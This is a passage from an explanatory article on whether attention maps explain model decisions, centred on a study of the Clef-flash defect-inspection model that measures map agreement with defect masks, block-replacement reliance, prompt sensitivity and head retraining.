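| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Learned combination | 0.72 | 1.00 |

AttnLRP traces an answer back through the network's layers. It did about as well as the learned combination but took 2.6 seconds per ten tokens, while the learned combination took 0.024 seconds. A drop of 1.00 means the probability fell to 37 percent of its original value, and a drop of 0.29 means it fell to 75 percent.

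Random scores should have a correlation near zero, but theirs is 0.31, possibly because the measure compares sets of regions of different sizes. Blocking more regions would usually have a larger effect, so even random scores would partly predict the effect. The difference between methods is therefore more meaningful than the correlations themselves, and average attention is only 0.09 above random.

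These learned maps have been tested with the same kind of blocking used to train them. They might predict the effect of changing pixels less well, since pixels also influence the answer through the encoder. They also don't transfer perfectly between tasks. On documents, numbers learned on math problems had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.70 for numbers learned on documents. Training on a mixture of tasks solved this.

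Another weakness matters more for diagnosing mistakes. Kang and colleagues trained the map only on examples that the model answered correctly. About a fifth of the way through reasoning that led to a wrong answer, the map's predictions became less accurate.

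## A worked case: a model that inspects products for defects

In October 2026 the internet company Cloudflare released Clef-flash, a model that answers fixed-choice questions about text and images by giving a probability for each option. It does not write text. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) calls it a decision model and recommends it for fast classification. A factory could give it photos of bottles from a production line and ask whether each one has a defect. When the model flags a bottle, the operator will want to know where to look, and a map of the model's attention seems an obvious way to show this.

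Researchers already make such maps for inspection. *Reasoning-Driven Anomaly Detection and Localization with Image-Level Supervision* (2026) turns the attention behind a model's written reasoning into pixel-level defect maps, and *EAGLE* (2026) reports more attention on the defect when predictions are correct. Clef-flash doesn't return its attention weights, but anyone who runs the model can recompute them. Lee (2026) did so in *Deciding Without Pointing*, compared the maps with outlines of the defects, and separately tested what the model's decisions depend on. Lee calls agreement with the known defects "plausibility", while *AnomalyJev* (2026), which scores written explanations of defects, calls it "faithfulness".

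### Two maps from one model

Clef-flash has a backbone and a decision head. The backbone is the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B, which Cloudflare trained further. It processes the image and the request in a single pass, then the much smaller head scores all the options in parallel, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026).

In Lee's setup, a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes a 16-by-16 grid of tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The request follows the image and contains a task ("Industrial visual inspection"), the product's name, a note that the product comes from a production line, a field called "defective", and a question about whether the product has a visible defect or any other anomaly.

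Information about the image can reach the decision by two routes. First, the backbone moves it into the vectors at the question, the options and the last token, which the head uses as summaries. Second, the head has its own attention, which draws on every position, including the 256 image tokens. A learned gate scales down what this attention contributes.

Lee made one map from the head and one from the backbone. The head map averages the attention weights from the option "true" to the image tokens, over two layers of 16 heads. The backbone map averages the weights from the question's tokens to the image tokens, over eight layers. The model card of *CoPaw Flash 9B*, another model built on Qwen3.5-9B, lists 32 layers, and only these eight have ordinary attention.

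### The masks and the scores

Most of the experiments use the MVTec AD dataset, which Bergmann and colleagues (*MVTec AD*, 2019) built from 5,354 photos of ten objects and five textures, with 73 types of defect. People made the defects in the test photos by hand and outlined them with pixel-precise masks, as *Variational Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes.

These masks suit Lee's question unusually well, because the question is whether there is a defect and the mask marks where it is. The annotators still had to decide which pixels to mark. According to Dataset Ninja, a site that catalogs datasets, they usually counted ambiguous and border pixels as defective. When a part was missing, they marked where it should have been. A model that recognized the gap from the parts around it would score lower for attending to those parts.

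Lee enlarged each map to 256 by 256 pixels, smoothed it slightly and computed its AUROC against the mask, one image at a time. The scores below are averages over the 1,258 defective test images.

| Map | AUROC against the masks |
|---|---|
| Head attention | 0.391 |
| Head attention for another image of the same product | 0.561 |
| Center prior | 0.760 |
| Backbone attention | 0.863 |

A different AUROC measures how well the model's decision separates defective products from good ones. It averaged 0.924 over the 15 products but was only 0.517 for pills. The model's probabilities were generally too low. Lee kept 70 percent of the test set for final tests, and at the default threshold the model flagged about 44 percent of the defective images in that portion.

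The model separates good products from defective ones well, but its head gives the defect less attention than most of the image. The backbone map finds the defects, although a center prior, which is just a fixed blob in the middle of the photo, reaches most of the same score. The backbone map closes 43 percent of the gap between the center prior and a perfect score. Pooling the pixels from all the images would have lowered the backbone map's score to 0.781 and raised the head map's somewhat, to 0.460.

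Lee checked several possible reasons for the head's low score. The head attends more to the object than to the background, and its AUROC within the object is even lower, at 0.289, so a preference for the background doesn't explain the score. Tokens that might be attention sinks are too rare to explain it either. The head map also scores worse than a map taken from another photo of the same product, so the low score depends on something in the individual image. The score is similar whether or not the model detects the defect. At the default threshold, the head map averaged 0.365 on detected defects and 0.376 on missed ones.

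It is unknown why the score is below chance rather than at chance. Reversing the map would raise the score to 0.609, still far below the center prior's. Lee doesn't propose reversal as a way to find defects, because the direction would be chosen after seeing the result and would be wrong for the larger Clef model, whose head map scored 0.549.

### Changing the question

Lee then kept the same images and changed the request. Some versions replaced only the question. Others also removed the inspection context: they changed the task to "Image description" and the field to "answer", and dropped the note and the separate product name. In the table, "bottle" stands for whichever product is in the photo. The last column covers only the eight products for which Lee could reliably separate the object from its background.

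| Question | Inspection context | Backbone map | Within the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect or other anomaly? | kept | 0.862 | 0.865 |
| Does this image show a bottle? | kept | 0.708 | 0.768 |
| Is this image in color? | kept | 0.613 | 0.688 |
| Does this image show a bottle? | removed | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Is this image in color? | removed | 0.314 | 0.437 |
| What kind of device took the photo? (reworded as yes/no) | removed | 0.334 | 0.520 |
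| Is the background uniform? | removed | 0.389 | 0.479 |

The backbone map scores about 0.10 above the center prior with the inspection question. It scores below the center prior with either of the other questions, and below chance without the inspection context.

The masks stay the same when the question changes, so this drop is partly desirable. A scratch is no more relevant than the rest of the photo to whether the photo is in color. If the score had stayed at 0.862, the map would have been highlighting defects whatever the question, making it a poor explanation of any particular answer. For the question about the background, an ideal map would highlight everything except the object, so for most objects it would score badly against a defect mask. These scores only measure agreement with the defect masks, so checking whether attention moved to the right places would require new annotations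 for each new question.

Part of the fall in the score is harder to justify. If the question is whether the image shows a bottle, the whole bottle is relevant, including the scratch. Yet this question had the lowest score of all when asked without the inspection context, partly because attention moved off the object. Replacing the inspection question with this one lowered the score by 0.154, and then removing the context lowered it by another 0.437.

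The context strongly hints at the task, because a request with a field called "defective" is still partly about defects even if the question is about color. Lee changed the task, note, product name and field together, so it isn't clear which mattered. The safe conclusion is that an agreement score applies only to the request used to measure it. A company could measure 0.862 with the full inspection request, deploy the model with a shorter one, and get a map that is worse than random.

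The changes come from where the request's tokens draw information. The image comes first in the sequence, so its vectors can't depend on the request. Lee confirmed on 20 photos that the image vectors were identical for every version of the request.

The head map, by contrast, scored between 0.383 and 0.391 for every request. The query vector used to compute it hardly changed either, so the test can't separate the influence of the image from that of the request.

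### What the decision relies on

Lee's first reliance test hid all 256 image tokens from the head's attention. Image AUROC changed by 0.000, and no decisions changed at the default threshold. The head map therefore shows attention that barely affects the decision. The decision can still depend on the image through the summary vectors, which contain information that the backbone took from it.

To test whether the model relied on the defect itself, Lee cut the image into an 8-by-8 grid and replaced chosen blocks with the matching blocks from the most similar normal photo of the same product.

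Replacing every block that contained part of the defect reversed 76.2 percent of the decisions on defects the model had detected at the default threshold. Replacing the same number of random blocks without defects reversed 3.4 percent. Both percentages exclude the defects the model missed, which were more than half of all defects.

Random blocks can fall on empty background, so Lee added stricter controls. One compared the defect with an equally large region elsewhere on the object, chosen so that replacing it left similar seams. Lee measured the margin, which is the model's score for "true" minus its score for "false". Replacing the defect lowered the margin by 1.31 more than replacing the other region did. A drop of that size would lower the probability of a defect from 0.70 to 0.39.

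In another control, Lee did the opposite, pasting the defect into a normal photo and comparing the effect with pasting normal blocks from a different photo into the same places. The defect raised the margin by 1.36 more than the normal blocks did for objects, and by 3.44 more for textures. Together these results are good evidence that the decision depends on the defect region in these images. They don't rule out that the model would react the same way to any unfamiliar pattern, including harmless ones.

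### Why the map doesn't track the reliance

Lee also replaced the 64 blocks one at a time and checked whether replacing the blocks with the most attention reduced the margin most. The rank correlation was −0.016 for the head map, which is unsurprising because the decision hardly uses that attention. It was only 0.030 for the backbone map, even though that map locates the defects and the decision depends on them.

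An invented example with six blocks shows how this can happen. The defect covers blocks A and B:

| Block replaced | Attention on the block | Drop in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| A (defect) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B (defect) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| F | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| A and B together | | 1.60 |

The map's AUROC is 1, and replacing the whole defect has a large effect. But the rank correlation between attention and the six single-block drops is only 0.03. The two halves of the scratch are redundant evidence, like "dull" and "flat" in the earlier film review. Replacing block F has a large effect for an unrelated reason, perhaps because the replacement cut through a printed label and left it misaligned.

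Lee's measurements are consistent with this. Replacing a single defect block lowered the margin by only 0.20 more than replacing a single block without a defect. Used as a map, the single-block drops had an AUROC of 0.630 against the masks, lower than the center prior's.

Such a weak signal limits how high the correlation could have been. If a map has an AUROC of A, and the mask covers a share p of the blocks, the rank correlation between the map and the mask is approximately

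$$\rho\approx(2A-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

Suppose the defect covers three of the 64 blocks. The single-block drops, with an AUROC of 0.630, would then have a correlation of about 0.10 with the mask, so even a map identical to the mask would score only about 0.10 in Lee's test. The backbone map would have a correlation of about 0.27 with the mask. If the map and the drops were related only because both tend to be higher on the defect, their expected correlation would be the product, 0.27 × 0.10, or about 0.03.

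This calculation is rough because real defects vary in size and the AUROCs come from pixels instead of blocks. It suggests that the backbone map locates the defect but gives almost no further information about which blocks affect the decision most. The 0.030 therefore isn't evidence that the decision ignores what the map highlights, but it does mean that an operator can't read a block's brightness as its influence on the decision.

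A mismatch is also likely because the map averages every attention head in eight layers, whether or not it contributes to the summary vectors used for the decision. Lee also looked for the link that *EAGLE* reports between attention on the defect and correct predictions. Lee found it when the backbone generated its own yes/no answer, although it varied between products, but did not detect it for the decision head's output.

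### Retraining the head

If the head's attention doesn't point at the defect, one remedy is to train the head to attend to it. *IADGPT* (2025) had already trained a vision-language model's attention to match defect masks. Lee retrained only Clef-flash's head, using normal photos from another inspection dataset, VisA, with artificial defects added. The training penalized attention that didn't match those defects.

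On MVTec AD, which the head hadn't seen during retraining, the head map's AUROC rose from 0.391 to 0.896. Two more runs from different random starting points reached 0.888 and 0.895. Without the attention penalty, the score was only 0.619, so the penalty produced most of the improvement.

The new map looks excellent, but it had a correlation of 0.002 with the drops in the retrained model's margin when individual blocks were replaced. This test is especially weak here, because replacing a single defect block no longer lowered the margin detectably more than replacing another block. Replacing the whole defect still had about as much effect as before. The result is best read as a lack of evidence that the map is faithful, not as proof that it is unfaithful. Either way, the rise from 0.391 to 0.896 gives no reason to trust the map more as an account of the decision.

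Retraining may also have made the model slightly worse at detecting defects. Image AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.04 in the three runs, but Lee counts this as inconclusive because the intervals include drops smaller than 0.03, the limit set in advance. When the model was trained on MVTec AD and tested on VisA, the head map didn't beat the center prior, and in two of three runs the model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of general yes/no questions, collapsed.

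Lee compared the retrained head with other ways of locating the defect:

| Method | What it needs | AUROC against the masks |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about nine areas of the image | Nine more questions | 0.816 |
| WinCLIP, which matches patches to descriptions of normal and damaged products | Nothing | 0.877 |
| Backbone attention, best layer | The inspection request, and labeled images to choose the layer | 0.888 |
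| Retrained head | Artificial defects and a training run | 0.896 |
| Comparing the backbone's vectors with those from normal photos | 60 normal photos, and labeled images to choose the layer | 0.933 |
| PatchCore, which compares patches with normal photos | 16 normal photos | 0.979 |

PatchCore agrees with the masks best, so an operator who only needs to find the scratch should probably use it. But PatchCore has no connection to Clef-flash, so its map can't explain why Clef-flash flagged the bottle.

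The comparison with normal photos shows that the backbone's vectors contain the defect's location, but not that the decision uses it. Outside the defect, the comparison's scores also didn't track the drops in the margin. Asking about nine areas is slower and coarser, but leaves detection unchanged. The area with the highest probability overlapped the defect in 78 percent of images, compared with 60 percent for always choosing the middle area.

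### How far the results extend

Results varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. The head map scored reliably below 0.5 for eight of the 15 products and above it for one, with no clear result for the other six. Replacing a single defect block had a clear effect in the expected direction for six products and in the opposite direction for two, cable and grid. Averaged over products, the effect was 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.37, so Lee limits the claim about reliance to the images tested. Lee didn't run the same product-by-product analysis for replacing the whole defect.

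The score also depended on the fill. On 150 images, the map of single-block drops scored 0.632 with blocks from normal photos, but only 0.51 to 0.57 with three other fills, including blur. Starting with a different fill could have made the reliance look weaker.

On VisA, the head map scored 0.443 and the center prior 0.824, so the head's poor agreement isn't limited to one dataset. Lee ran the reliance tests only on MVTec AD. Both models tested come from the same family, and the larger one's head map also scored below the center prior. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef-omni with full multimodality* (2026) adds a third model, which also handles audio, but the study doesn't cover it. Cloudflare hasn't published the models' training data, which may include these public images.

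Lee designed the changed requests, the product-by-product analysis and several of the block controls after seeing the first results. This leaves more room for chance findings than a single plan fixed at the start, although Lee registered each follow-up before running it. One registered prediction, that the backbone map would still beat the center prior with neutral questions, was wrong.
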